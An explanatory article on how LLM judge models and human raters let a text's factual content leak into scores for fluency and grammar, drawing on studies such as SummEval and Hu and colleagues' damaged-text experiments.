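# Separating linguistic form from content when a model grades generated text

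## What are form and content in a generated text, and why grade them apart?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce far more summaries, translations and answers than people can grade, so researchers give much of the grading to other language models. A model that scores or compares texts is called a judge model, and the practice is called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). The judge often has to grade several qualities of one text, including both its form and its content. Form is how the text is worded, which covers grammar, spelling, word choice, idiom and flow. Content covers the text's claims, whether they are true, how well they fit a source document and how relevant they are to the request.

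A judge that understands a text also takes in its claims, so a false claim may lower a score that should depend only on wording. Good prose can also raise a score for accuracy. Both are cases of leakage, which occurs when a criterion's score changes because of a quality the criterion should exclude.

### How a judge model returns a grade

The judge is a language model prompted with an instruction, the criteria, a scale and the text under review. The model writes a verdict, and a short program extracts the number or letter.

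In pointwise grading, the judge receives one text and returns a score. A sample template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the model write out its reasoning and then give an integer from 1 to 10. In pairwise grading, the judge receives two responses to the same question and picks the better one. The pairwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allows the answers A, B and tie. A judge may also rank a whole list, work from a reference answer, or add an explanation and suggestions for improvement, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025).

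The guide's pointwise template uses a single score for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, which merges form and content. A prompt for one criterion has to be more specific. The fluency prompt in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the model the role of a linguistic expert, restricts it to judging language quality, and defines five scores from 0 to 4, each with a sample sentence. "The results was showing that experiment succeed good" illustrates a 2, understandable but flawed. A 0 is word salad, and a 4 is prose indistinguishable from good human writing. The prompt also contains an exclusion instruction, which names what must not affect the score, here factual content and relevance.

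### The criteria

Grammaticality is the narrowest of the criteria. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) define it in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* as the degree to which a text is free of grammatical errors. A grader can count these errors, and a text with none gets the highest score.

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) defines fluency as the linguistic quality that makes a text natural, grammatical and easy to read, as though a native speaker had written it, and adds that it is independent of factual accuracy. Fluency has no upper limit, because a text without errors can still become more fluent if a better word replaces a stiff one. This is why *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) classes grammaticality as correctness and fluency as goodness.

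Style covers choices among acceptable ways to say something, such as register, tone, length and formatting. Often neither end of a style scale is better in itself, since formality suits a legal notice but not a text message to a friend. Style also differs from fluency. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, describe the recognisable manner of chatbots as polished phrasing, hedging, affirming phrases and very regular structure. Readers may tire of such prose even though it is fluent. In practice, a fluency scale may still measure style. The one with the sample sentences separates a 3 from a 4 partly by whether the text has the style of a native speaker.

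Content can be judged for faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source, and for factual accuracy, which is agreement with the world. The two usually go together, but a text can have one without the other. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BBC article about the London mayoral election that never mentions the year. One model's summary called it the "2016 London mayoral election", a detail that is accurate but unfaithful because the year is correct but doesn't come from the article. A summary can also be faithful but inaccurate, if it repeats an error from a source that is wrong or out of date. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for invented content, makes a similar distinction, since a text can be consistent with everything the model had access to and still be false, for instance because the facts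 have since changed.

A judge needs different information to grade each of these. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, sort criteria by whether a grader must consult only the text, the text and the input, or the text and something outside the system. Fluency needs only the text, faithfulness also needs the source, and accuracy needs knowledge of the world. For a human grader, this is almost a list of the materials to provide. A judge model, however, also has extensive world knowledge from its training, which nobody can withhold from it.

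### One sentence in four versions

A small example shows what separate grading should look like. The fluency scores below use the 0 to 4 scale described above.

| Version | Text | Ideal fluency score | Ideal accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and true | The Danube flows through Vienna and Budapest before it reaches the Black Sea. | 4 | high |
| Fluent and false | The Danube flows through Vienna and Budapest before it reaches the Baltic Sea. | 4 | low |
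| Clumsy and true | The Danube is flow through Vienna and Budapest before it reach to Black Sea. | 2 | high |
| Clumsy and false | The Danube is flow through Vienna and Budapest before it reach to Baltic Sea. | 2 | low |

An ideal fluency judge gives the two fluent sentences equal scores and the two clumsy sentences equal scores, because the sentences in each pair differ only in one word, the name of a sea. If F is the fluency score, the leakage from truth into fluency is F(fluent, true) − F(fluent, false), which should be zero. The clumsy pair gives a second estimate, which may differ from the first. When the judge compares the two fluent sentences directly, it should declare a tie. If the prompt forbids ties, it should pick the true sentence about half the time over many such pairs.

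The middle two rows show why form and content need separate scores. A single overall grade might put both sentences near the middle, although the clumsy true one needs copy editing and the fluent false one will mislead people. Maynez and colleagues had human annotators check several systems' summaries of 500 articles. The annotators found unsupported material in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries, yet the sample summaries printed in the paper all read fluently. Those systems are long out of date, so the rate is weak evidence about current models, but the study does show that fluent wording does little to guarantee that the claims are supported.

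One objection to the table is that a factual error can itself make a sentence less fluent. In their 2025 taxonomy, Belz and colleagues describe fluent text as text that readers absorb readily, without anything that makes them stop. "Baltic" would make a reader who knows some geography stop, so by that description the false sentence is a little less fluent, at least for that reader, and a judge would not be wrong to mark it down. Belz and colleagues also classify fluency as a quality of the output as a whole, not of its form. Samuel and colleagues avoid the difficulty by stipulating that accuracy doesn't count towards fluency. The ideal leakage figure is therefore zero only if fluency is defined to exclude accuracy, which is sensible for anyone who wants to learn something from the fluency score that the accuracy score doesn't already contain.

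Content can fail by being nonsense as well as by being false. The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the standard example in 1957: "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." English speakers recognise at once that the sentence is grammatical. The adjectives precede the noun, the verb agrees with it, and the adverb follows the verb. But the sentence makes no sense, because nothing colourless is green and ideas don't sleep. Reversing the order of the words makes it ungrammatical as well.

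A grammaticality judge should give Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" full marks, but the right fluency score is less obvious. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests several definitions of fluency in judge prompts. The detailed version requires "clear meanings", which Chomsky's sentence lacks, while the simplified version requires only that individual sentences be grammatical and well written. One could also argue that "sleep furiously" is an odd pairing of words, and so a fault of idiom, which is part of form. The example shows that a sentence can be grammatical without making sense, but it doesn't settle whether fluency should require both.

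### Adequacy, fluency and a confusion of names

People scored form and content separately before they used models as judges. In machine translation, human raters have long graded fluency separately from adequacy, which is how much of the original's meaning the translation keeps. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) lists adequacy and fluency as the usual criteria. (NLG is natural language generation, the study of programs that write.) Separate scores suit translation well because a system can produce a smooth sentence with the wrong meaning or a broken one with the right meaning, and these faults need different fixes.

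However, *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a study of how to grade explanations, reports that translation researchers almost never properly defined fluency for their annotators. They relied instead on intuition and on questions such as "how do you judge the fluency of this translation?" Fluency was considered for the study's own rubric but dropped because a published definition overlapped with two existing criteria.

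Howcroft and colleagues measured the extent of this confusion in 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people had evaluated generated text. They found 478 evaluations under 204 criterion names, and no definition for 279 of those evaluations. When they grouped the evaluations by what the researchers seemed to have measured, they had 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" had the most meanings, with 15 different meanings or combinations of meanings. That count is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed about which criterion a paper had assessed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even the five most consistent annotators reached only 0.25 in the last test, which came before a final revision of the guidelines. But such disagreement among nine specialists is also a sign of the confusion.

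Belz and colleagues documented the same confusion in their 2020 paper by comparing definitions. One group defined fluency as proper, grammatical English, another defined grammaticality in nearly the same words, and a third defined coherence as grammaticality and fluency. So two papers that both report a gain in fluency may have measured different things.

Prompts for judge models define fluency inconsistently too. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that had used judge models on SummEval, a popular collection of summaries with human ratings. For fluency, the original raters had assessed the quality of individual sentences. One paper's prompt instead listed grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure. Another kept the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The third gave no definition and had the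 judge decide which summary was more fluent "relative to the passage", which brings faithfulness to the source document into a judgment about wording. When a judge's scores disagree with human ratings in these cases, the judge may have been rating a different quality.

### Three uses for a score of form alone

Developers of models for smaller languages need to know whether the output sounds native. Many train their models on text machine-translated from English, and these models can do well on standard benchmarks while writing stilted prose. Samuel and colleagues compared two Norwegian Bokmål models, one trained on translated answers and one that learned only from its own Norwegian output. Five native speakers preferred the second model's fluency in 67.5% of comparisons. A score that combined fluency with correctness could have hidden this difference.

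Separate grades also help researchers evaluate steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. Steering can make a model keep returning to a topic such as Winston Churchill, but steering too strongly damages the prose. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score the presence of the concept, fluency and instruction-following separately, each from 0 to 2. When steering succeeded in inserting the concept, fluency fell sharply, partly because the texts were repetitive.

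Leakage would be particularly harmful when grading steered models. A successfully steered model brings up its topic where it doesn't belong, which makes the content strange. If the judge marks strange content down as disfluent, part of the measured loss of quality comes from the judge, not from steering. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports this loss using the harmonic mean of the fluency score f and the instruction score i, 2fi/(f + i), which can magnify the judge's error. A reply with i = 2 and f = 1 gets about 1.33, and one with f = 0 gets 0, however well it followed the instruction.

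The remaining use is to check that further training has not damaged a model's prose. Anand and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. One commercial detector flagged 98.5% of the assistants' texts as machine-written, against 9.2% of the raw models' texts. This is a change in style, not evidence of worse fluency, so a developer would want a fluency score as well. Samuel and colleagues cite work by Kunz in which even brief training on translated text did lead to a rapid loss of fluency.

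### Where the boundary is unclear

In the QCET taxonomy, Belz and colleagues put syntax, word order, formality and the choice between near-synonyms under form, and topic, truth, consistency and coherence under content. They found the two easy to separate except in a few edge cases. Weak models produce those cases all the time, so they matter more for judging fluency than their small number suggests. Grading prompts differ in how they classify these cases, and some don't address them.

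- **A wrong word.** "The Danube flows out of the Black Sea" may be a learner's slip with a preposition or a false belief about geography. Nothing in the sentence decides between them.
- **A self-contradiction.** "The Danube, which never leaves Germany, reaches the sea in Romania" is grammatical throughout. The taxonomy treats consistency as content, yet one paper it quotes had included "correct logic" in its definition of fluency. A judge can also spot the clash from the text alone, so withholding the source doesn't keep it out of the score.
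- **Repetition.** Belz and colleagues divide this one. A string of words that recurs needlessly is a fault of form, and a point made twice in different words is a fault of content. Hu and colleagues, who damaged texts on purpose to test judge models, wrote "cheaper at a lower price" and counted it as damage to fluency. Under the taxonomy's division it would be a fault of content.
- **An off-topic reply.** Relevance depends on the request, so a fluency judge that never receives the request cannot penalise its absence. That is the arrangement in AxBench, a steering benchmark whose fluency judge, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) explains, receives neither the instruction nor the concept. But if "natural" means natural in context, the request matters again. A question about an overdrawn bank account is perfectly good English and a bizarre thing to find in a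 recipe.
- **A reply in the wrong language.** The fluency criterion in *Steerable by Design* is whether the reply is "coherent English". Read literally, it gives an elegant French paragraph a zero. That makes sense if the user wrote in English and expected English back. It makes much less sense if the experimenter was steering the model towards French, which Macocco and colleagues name as one of the properties people try to induce.

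## Do human graders keep form and content apart?

Human graders often mix form with content too, although some do so much less than others. Researchers usually test a judge model by comparing its scores with human ones, so a judge that mixes form and content in the same way as the human graders will look accurate.

### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the problem in 1920. He wrote that raters tended to think of a person as "rather good or rather inferior" in general, and that this feeling coloured their judgment of each separate quality (quoted in CiteOriginal's *Quoted Definition*). Psychologists now call this the halo effect.

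One of Thorndike's judges rated 137 aviation cadets. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, the judge's ratings for intelligence correlated with those for character at 0.64, leadership at 0.58 and physique at 0.51. The correlation with physique is the most suspicious, since there is little reason to expect more intelligent cadets to be much better built.

The other two figures are harder to interpret, because intelligence may really help a cadet to lead. Similarly, a writer who proofreads carefully probably checks facts carefully too, so fluency and accuracy scores could rise together even if the rater kept them perfectly separate.

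The correlation between fluency and accuracy scores can't show whether raters keep the two qualities apart. Suppose a text has true fluency f and true accuracy a, each with variance 1, and the correlation between them is r. If each quality also affects the rater's score for the other, the fluency score is F = f + μa and the accuracy score is A = a + λf, where μ and λ measure this leakage. The covariance of the two scores is then r(1 + λμ) + λ + μ. A covariance of 0.5 could come from r = 0.5 with no leakage, or from r = 0 with μ and λ both at 0.25. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to change one quality, hold the other fixed, and see which scores change.

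### Translation raters

Much of the early evidence on text comes from machine translation and is correlational. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) had more than 100 people judge translations between English and four other languages. For part of the work, raters scored adequacy from 1 (none of the meaning) to 5 (all of it) and fluency from 1 ("Incomprehensible") to 5 ("Flawless English"). The two scores correlated so highly that the researchers suspected the distinction between them might be false.

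Their set-up made the distinction hard to keep, though. Raters had only the labels, with no guidance on how many errors separate a 4 from a 3, and many made up their own rules. The screen also showed the source sentence and a correct reference translation, so anyone scoring fluency could see the intended meaning. And "Incomprehensible" is an odd label for the lowest fluency score, because it concerns meaning.

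Some of the correlation was probably real. Denkowski and Lavie (2010), in *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation*, point out that a badly garbled translation has to score low on adequacy because raters can hardly find any meaning in it. One 2007 translation of a German question about whether the US could sustain its occupation of Iraq begins "The United States is maintained, if the Iraqi people, not food". They add that a translation can hardly carry the full meaning unless it is close to fluent, because small changes in word order or word endings can alter the sense. If they are right, the correlation should be weaker for current systems, which seldom produce garbled text and can be fluent but wrong.

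The fluency scores were also unreliable. Two raters gave the same fluency score 40% of the time, and on a five-point scale chance would produce 20%. The kappa coefficient, which corrects for chance, is therefore (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25. When raters instead ranked several translations from best to worst, kappa rose to 0.37, and the organisers made ranking the default the next year. Ranking improved agreement but no longer separated wording from meaning, since a single rank covers both. Another evaluation series, run by the US standards agency NIST, kept adequacy and dropped fluency.

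A different response was to control what each person could see. Denkowski and Lavie describe a 2009 task in which one group corrected translations until they were fluent, without seeing a reference. Another group then judged whether the corrected versions matched the reference's meaning. The first group couldn't penalise a translation for departing from the reference, but they could still notice an obviously absurd claim. Hiding the reference therefore removes only one way for content to affect judgments of fluency.

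### Experts and crowd workers on the same summaries

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) can be used to compare two groups of human raters. Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 news articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency (faithfulness to the article), fluency and relevance. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts had all written papers or a thesis on summarisation.

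Three summaries of one story, about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace, show the difference. The figures are average scores.

| Summary | Experts: fluency | Experts: consistency | Crowd: fluency | Crowd: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and correct | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Readable, with factual mistakes | 4.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Correct, with stuttering such as "camera camera camera" | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

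The experts' scores are close to ideal. They took three points off consistency for the factual mistakes and almost nothing off fluency, and they did the reverse for the stuttering. The crowd gave the first two summaries the same fluency score and nearly the same consistency score. When the crowd reacted to the stuttering, it lowered both scores. These cases show that experts can separate fluency from consistency, but Fabbri and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often experts do so.

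In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used the full set to measure how closely scores for different criteria agreed within each group. They treated the scores for two criteria as if they came from two raters and computed Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Among the crowd workers, every pair of criteria fell between 0.36 and 0.57, with a mean of 0.45. Fabbri and colleagues had reported agreement of 0.49 among the workers themselves. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the calculations differ, but they suggest that a crowd score for fluency resembled a crowd score for relevance about as much as one worker's scores resembled another's.

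The experts' alpha between fluency and consistency, the pair that matters most here, was 0.43, about the same as the crowd's average. Between coherence and relevance, it was 0.52. The other four pairs were slightly negative, which pulled the experts' mean down to 0.05, so the low mean doesn't show a clean separation.

Those negative values also need care, because alpha falls when the scores on two criteria are at different levels, even if they rise and fall together. The experts gave most summaries nearly full scores for fluency and consistency (the median expert fluency score was 5 for 86% of them) and lower scores for coherence and relevance. The crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion. The gap between 0.45 and 0.05 therefore probably exaggerates how much better the experts separated the criteria. An ordinary correlation would be a fairer comparison because it ignores differences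 in level.

The 0.43 correlation could reflect a real link or a halo effect. In Fabbri and colleagues' results, the three systems with the lowest expert scores for consistency also had the three lowest scores for fluency. Those systems may have been poor at both, or experts who had come to dislike a system's output may have marked it down on both.

The experts were an imperfect standard in other ways too. In the first round of scoring, their agreement was 0.41, lower than the crowd's. It reached 0.71 only after a second round, in which they rechecked scores that were far from a colleague's and could see the colleague's scores. Some of that rise must come from correcting mistakes, but the experts may also have deferred to each other.

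Anyone who tests a judge model on SummEval therefore has to choose whether to compare it with the experts or the crowd workers. Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two groups' average scores. A judge that closely matched the crowd would mostly be reproducing a general impression, whatever criterion it was given. Haldar and colleagues used the median expert score as their standard, which is the better choice for studying separate criteria.

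### Tone and the number of errors people notice

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, went beyond correlations by changing the texts. They first gave crowd workers responses that a model had written for different requests, which made the responses irrelevant but no less accurate. The workers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant. They also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an opinion of a response and then find errors to match.

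The main experiment varied tone. Five language models answered requests for summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and sometimes with one to sound cautious and unsure. The researchers asked crowd workers to mark whether each response contained a factual error, checking facts on Wikipedia or Google and judging each type of error separately where possible. Because a change of tone might also change the true number of errors, the researchers checked a sample of responses themselves.

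| Tone of the response | Crowd found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

In every row the crowd marked fewer responses as wrong than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive text. As a result, the crowd's marks made the assertive responses look the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, the reverse of the researchers' findings. Someone choosing between two models based on the crowd's marks would have picked the less accurate one because its responses sounded more confident.

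The exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers checked 300 responses for each type of error, or about 60 for each of the five settings in the experiment, so 12.5% is at most eight responses. They also knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for these problems to explain, but the ranking of the three tones by true error rate is less certain.

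One could also object that assertiveness is partly a matter of content. "The recipe may need sugar" makes a weaker claim than "The recipe needs sugar", so it is harder to prove false. The cautious responses were also shorter and contained fewer claims. These differences would explain why cautious text had fewer real errors, but not why the crowd found more errors in it.

Complex language did much less than a confident tone to make claims look true to these raters. Two further settings had the models write in simple or complex language, and the rate of factual errors the crowd found barely differed, at 5.1% for simple text and 4.4% for complex text. Tone also affected how the crowd judged repetition, which they found in 1.2% of the assertive responses, while the researchers found it in 10.5%.

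Hosking and colleagues couldn't run the same test on fluency because the models made so few grammar and spelling mistakes. Their experiment therefore tests whether wording affects accuracy scores, but not whether false content affects fluency scores.

### Definitions, raters and training

Hu and colleagues also showed the damaged texts described earlier to 40 professional annotators. Each annotator saw an original and a damaged version side by side and compared them on one criterion, saying whether one was better, the two were equal, or it was impossible to tell. The 18 kinds of damage and 11 criteria made 198 combinations, and for each one the researchers had decided in advance whether the damage should affect the criterion.

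The annotators' verdict matched the intended one in 94.4% of combinations (11 mismatches) when they used the most detailed definitions. The rate fell to 76.8% (46 mismatches) when the criterion was defined as little more than "whether the target text is fluent". It was 90.9% with definitions that described every point on the scale, so extra length did not help by itself.

Each of these verdicts pools 16 answers (four annotators on each of four texts), which hides individual mistakes. When Hu and colleagues took a vote on each text first and then combined the four results, the figures dropped to 87.9% and 71.7%. The task was also easier than ordinary grading, because annotators saw the two versions side by side. They could spot the damage and check whether the definition covered it, whereas someone scoring a single text has to notice the fault without a comparison. The study is good evidence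 that definitions matter, but 94.4% is too high an estimate of how well a single rater separates criteria.

It does offer direct evidence on whether false content affects fluency ratings. One kind of damage reversed facts, so that a summary of a chat in which Brian advises against Apple tablets now had Brian calling Apple the best brand. Given the detailed definition of fluency, the annotators' pooled judgment was that such contradictions did not reduce fluency. Judge models tested on the same texts failed to separate the two. The annotators did overlook needless repetition, even though the definition mentioned it, and told the researchers that repetition is common and easy to ignore.

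The choice of raters also matters. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for evaluating long summaries, describes a qualification test in which people had to detect errors planted in summaries. Crowd workers were right 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. The test measured attention and skill rather than the ability to separate criteria, but a rater who can't find the errors has little more than a general impression to go on.

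Hosking and colleagues recommend precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of knowledgeable annotators, though they did not test that combination. Instructions are unlikely to be enough without suitable raters. SummEval's crowd workers had the same definitions as the experts, but their scores on the four criteria were still nearly interchangeable.

The order of the questions can also affect the scores. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from people who had just checked a response for specific errors and from people who had not. The first group's scores followed the errors more closely, so a rater who grades accuracy before fluency may let the errors influence the fluency score.

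## How much do errors of content change a judge model's fluency score, and why?

The experiments on tone did not settle whether false content lowers fluency scores. Hu and colleagues tested this by giving judge models the same damaged texts they had shown to human annotators. Reversing the facts in a text lowered its fluency score nearly as much as filling it with spelling mistakes. The models they tested are now about three years old, and newer studies cover only parts of the question, so the size of the effect in current judges is uncertain. Several causes are plausible, some with much better evidence than others.

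### Damaging one quality at a time

Hu and colleagues suspected leakage after GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, scored the SummEval summaries. Its scores for one criterion sometimes correlated better with the experts' scores for a different criterion than with their scores for the same one. Its scores for the four criteria also correlated with one another more strongly than the experts' did. These correlations could come from leakage or from a real link between two qualities, so the researchers built texts in which only one quality had changed.

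The researchers started with 1,000 good texts: 400 summaries of news articles and chats, 300 paraphrases and 300 descriptions of data tables. They damaged each text in 18 ways, for instance by misspelling words, moving sentences or reversing facts. They used simple rules for four kinds of damage and GPT-4 for the other 14, giving it examples they had written by hand.

The 11 criteria form a tree. Overall quality is at the top and divides into readability and adequacy (how well the text matches what the task needs from its source). Fluency comes under readability, grammaticality under fluency, and faithfulness under adequacy. Damage to one criterion should lower only that criterion and the ones above it. Misspelled words, for example, should lower grammaticality, fluency, readability and overall quality, but not faithfulness.

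The judge received the task, the source, the text and one criterion. It wrote a short analysis and then a score from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged ten such scores. For damage j and criterion i, they calculated the average drop:

sᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₖ [M(xₖ, vₖ, cᵢ) − M(pⱼ(xₖ), vₖ, cᵢ)]

N is the number of texts, xₖ is an original text, and pⱼ(xₖ) is its damaged version. cᵢ is the criterion, vₖ is the other material in the prompt, and M is the judge's score. The originals scored around 5 on every criterion, so the largest possible drop is about 4 points.

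Hu and colleagues used these drops in two tests. The directional expectation test checks whether the score falls on criteria that the damage should affect. The invariance test checks whether the score stays the same on criteria that the damage shouldn't affect, where any drop is leakage. They applied the tests only where the annotators had agreed with them about whether the score should fall.

### How far GPT-3.5's scores fell

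The table gives the average drop for eight of the 18 kinds of damage. The first three damage form and the other five damage content.

| Damage | Fluency | Grammaticality | Faithfulness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 3.65 | 0.69 | 1.70 |
| Words in the wrong order | 2.97 | 3.36 | 0.80 | 1.88 |
| Wrong verb forms | 2.43 | 2.97 | 0.56 | 1.30 |
| Reversed facts | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.49 | 3.09 |
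| Swapped names and things | 1.97 | 2.11 | 2.57 | 2.20 |
| A statement negated | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Invented details | 0.27 | 0.41 | 1.01 | 0.39 |
| An invented extra sentence | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Reversing facts lowered the average fluency score by 2.80 points, or 70% of the possible drop, to about 2.2. One of the study's fluency definitions describes a 2 as a text with major grammatical errors and missing components, but the texts with reversed facts had neither.

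Errors of content affected scores for form much more than errors of form affected scores for content. Reversing facts lowered the fluency score 80% as much as it lowered the faithfulness score, while spelling mistakes lowered the faithfulness score only 21% as much as they lowered the fluency score.

Contradicting the source lowered fluency scores far more than adding invented details did. Invented details lowered faithfulness by a full point but fluency by only 0.27. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was oversensitive to conflicts with the source and penalized claims it couldn't verify more lightly.

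The small drops for negation have a different explanation. GPT-3.5 mostly missed these errors, and a judge can mark down fluency only for errors it notices. In the example that Hu and colleagues print, the damaged summary says that Josh will not call Brian, when in fact he will. Even GPT-3.5's score for non-contradiction, the criterion that negation directly violates, fell by only 0.61.

In the printed example of reversed facts, every sentence contains something false. A text with a single mistake, such as the Danube sentence with the wrong sea or a long answer with one wrong date, would probably lose less than 2.80 points.

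### Did the prompt invite the penalty?

The judge always saw the source, although rating fluency doesn't require it. Without the chat, nobody could tell that a summary in which Brian recommends Apple tablets is wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much leakage would remain if the source were hidden.

That limits the result, but it doesn't make the set-up unrealistic. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, from October 2026, includes fluency prompts that still show the judge the conversation being summarized. One variant also adds a reference summary, although it asks only about grammar and readability.

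The definition of fluency is a more serious worry, because the detailed version asks for "clear meanings", which might seem to justify a judge's lower scores for bad content. But "Apple is the best brand" has a clear meaning even if Brian never said it, and the annotators, who read the same definition, did not count reversed facts against fluency.

The grammaticality scores are stronger evidence because a loose definition of fluency can't explain why they fell. Under their definition, the judge must assess grammar "regardless of its content and meaning", yet reversed facts still lowered the scores by 2.78.

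### GPT-4 and newer judges

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at keeping the others steady. Hu and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 on a fifth of the data because of the cost, found that grammar mistakes and contradictions were especially likely to affect its scores on unrelated criteria.

A likely reason is that GPT-4 detected more errors. Negating a statement lowered GPT-4's overall score for it by 1.93 points, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5. If a judge lowers its fluency score for any error it detects, it will do so more often when it detects more errors.

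On SummEval, GPT-4's fluency scores correlated at 0.62 with the experts' scores, against 0.41 for GPT-3.5, yet GPT-4 seemed to mix the criteria more. Agreement with human ratings therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge separates the criteria. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically to grade, did worst on both tests.

These were the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the evidence on newer judges is less direct. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on damaged titles and summaries in seven languages. It used a similar score difference to compare languages, not to measure leakage between criteria. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, the residual correlation between 12 newer judges' scores for separate traits averaged 0.264, which suggests that these judges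 still mix the traits to some extent.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer judges on a content criterion, whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. When an edit changed the wording but not how far the claim went, the verdict stayed the same 94.5% of the time. When an edit did change how far the claim went, according to human annotators, the verdict changed only 31.9% of the time.

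The 94.5% is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers used a cut-off to turn each judge's graded score into a verdict, and compared the judges at cut-offs where at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. A judge that gave every text the same verdict would score 100% on that half of the test. A steady score is therefore not proof that a judge separates form from content well, and the result is not direct evidence about fluency.

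### A default idea of quality

The best evidence about causes comes from Hu and colleagues, who ran the test with only the criterion's name, only its definition, the single word "Aspect", or no criterion at all. The judges still reacted to bad grammar and contradictions in a similar way. They concluded that the judges had a default way of evaluating text, which affected the score whatever criterion the prompt named.

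Other results fit this explanation. Rewriting the definitions at five levels of detail barely changed GPT-3.5's pattern of scores, although less detailed definitions made its scores for different criteria more alike. Its written analyses also included comments on qualities it hadn't been asked about. Chehbouni and colleagues treat this as a problem of discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure of one thing not also pick up another.

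The default can't be an overall grade mixed into every score in a fixed proportion, though, because the proportion varies between scores. Suppose a score's drop is (1 − w) times the correct drop plus w times the drop in overall quality. Where the correct drop is zero, w is the observed drop divided by the overall drop. For fluency, w is about 0.9 with reversed facts (2.80 / 3.09) and with swapped names and things. For faithfulness, w is about 0.4 with all three kinds of grammatical damage. Relative to the drop in overall quality, bad grammar lowered GPT-3.5's faithfulness scores much less than contradictions lowered its fluency scores.

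Newer judges may also apply standards that their prompts don't mention. One way to check is to measure how well a judge's scores for the stated criteria predict its overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that these scores explained 74% of the variation in verdicts from GPT-4o mini, but only 10% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The unexplained variation could come from unstated standards or from random inconsistency, and this calculation doesn't distinguish between them.

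Long lists of criteria may make the mixing worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading rubrics, describes a "criteria entanglement bias" that grows with the number of dimensions in a rubric. Long lists can't be the main cause in Hu and colleagues' experiment, because each prompt contained only one criterion.

### Errors of meaning that disturb reading

The drops of 0.69 and 0.80 in faithfulness may include some justified penalties that look like leakage. Moving words around or misspelling names can change who did what, which gives a judge some reason to lower the faithfulness score.

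This is a much weaker explanation for the drop in fluency score after a factual error. A false statement about tablets is as easy to read as a true one, especially for someone who hasn't seen the source.

Fluency and content overlap more when a text contradicts itself or is nonsense, like Chomsky's sentence, because a reader may have to reread it. Reversed facts are a better test of whether content errors leak into the fluency score, because the sentence still makes sense.

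### A preference for familiar text

Language models predict the next piece of a text, and judges tend to favour text that is easy for them to predict. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the words a higher probability. "The Danube reaches the Black Sea" should have a lower perplexity than "The Danube reaches the Baltic Sea", because the true version appears far more often in the model's training data. A judge that treats predictable text as fluent would give the false sentence a lower fluency score.

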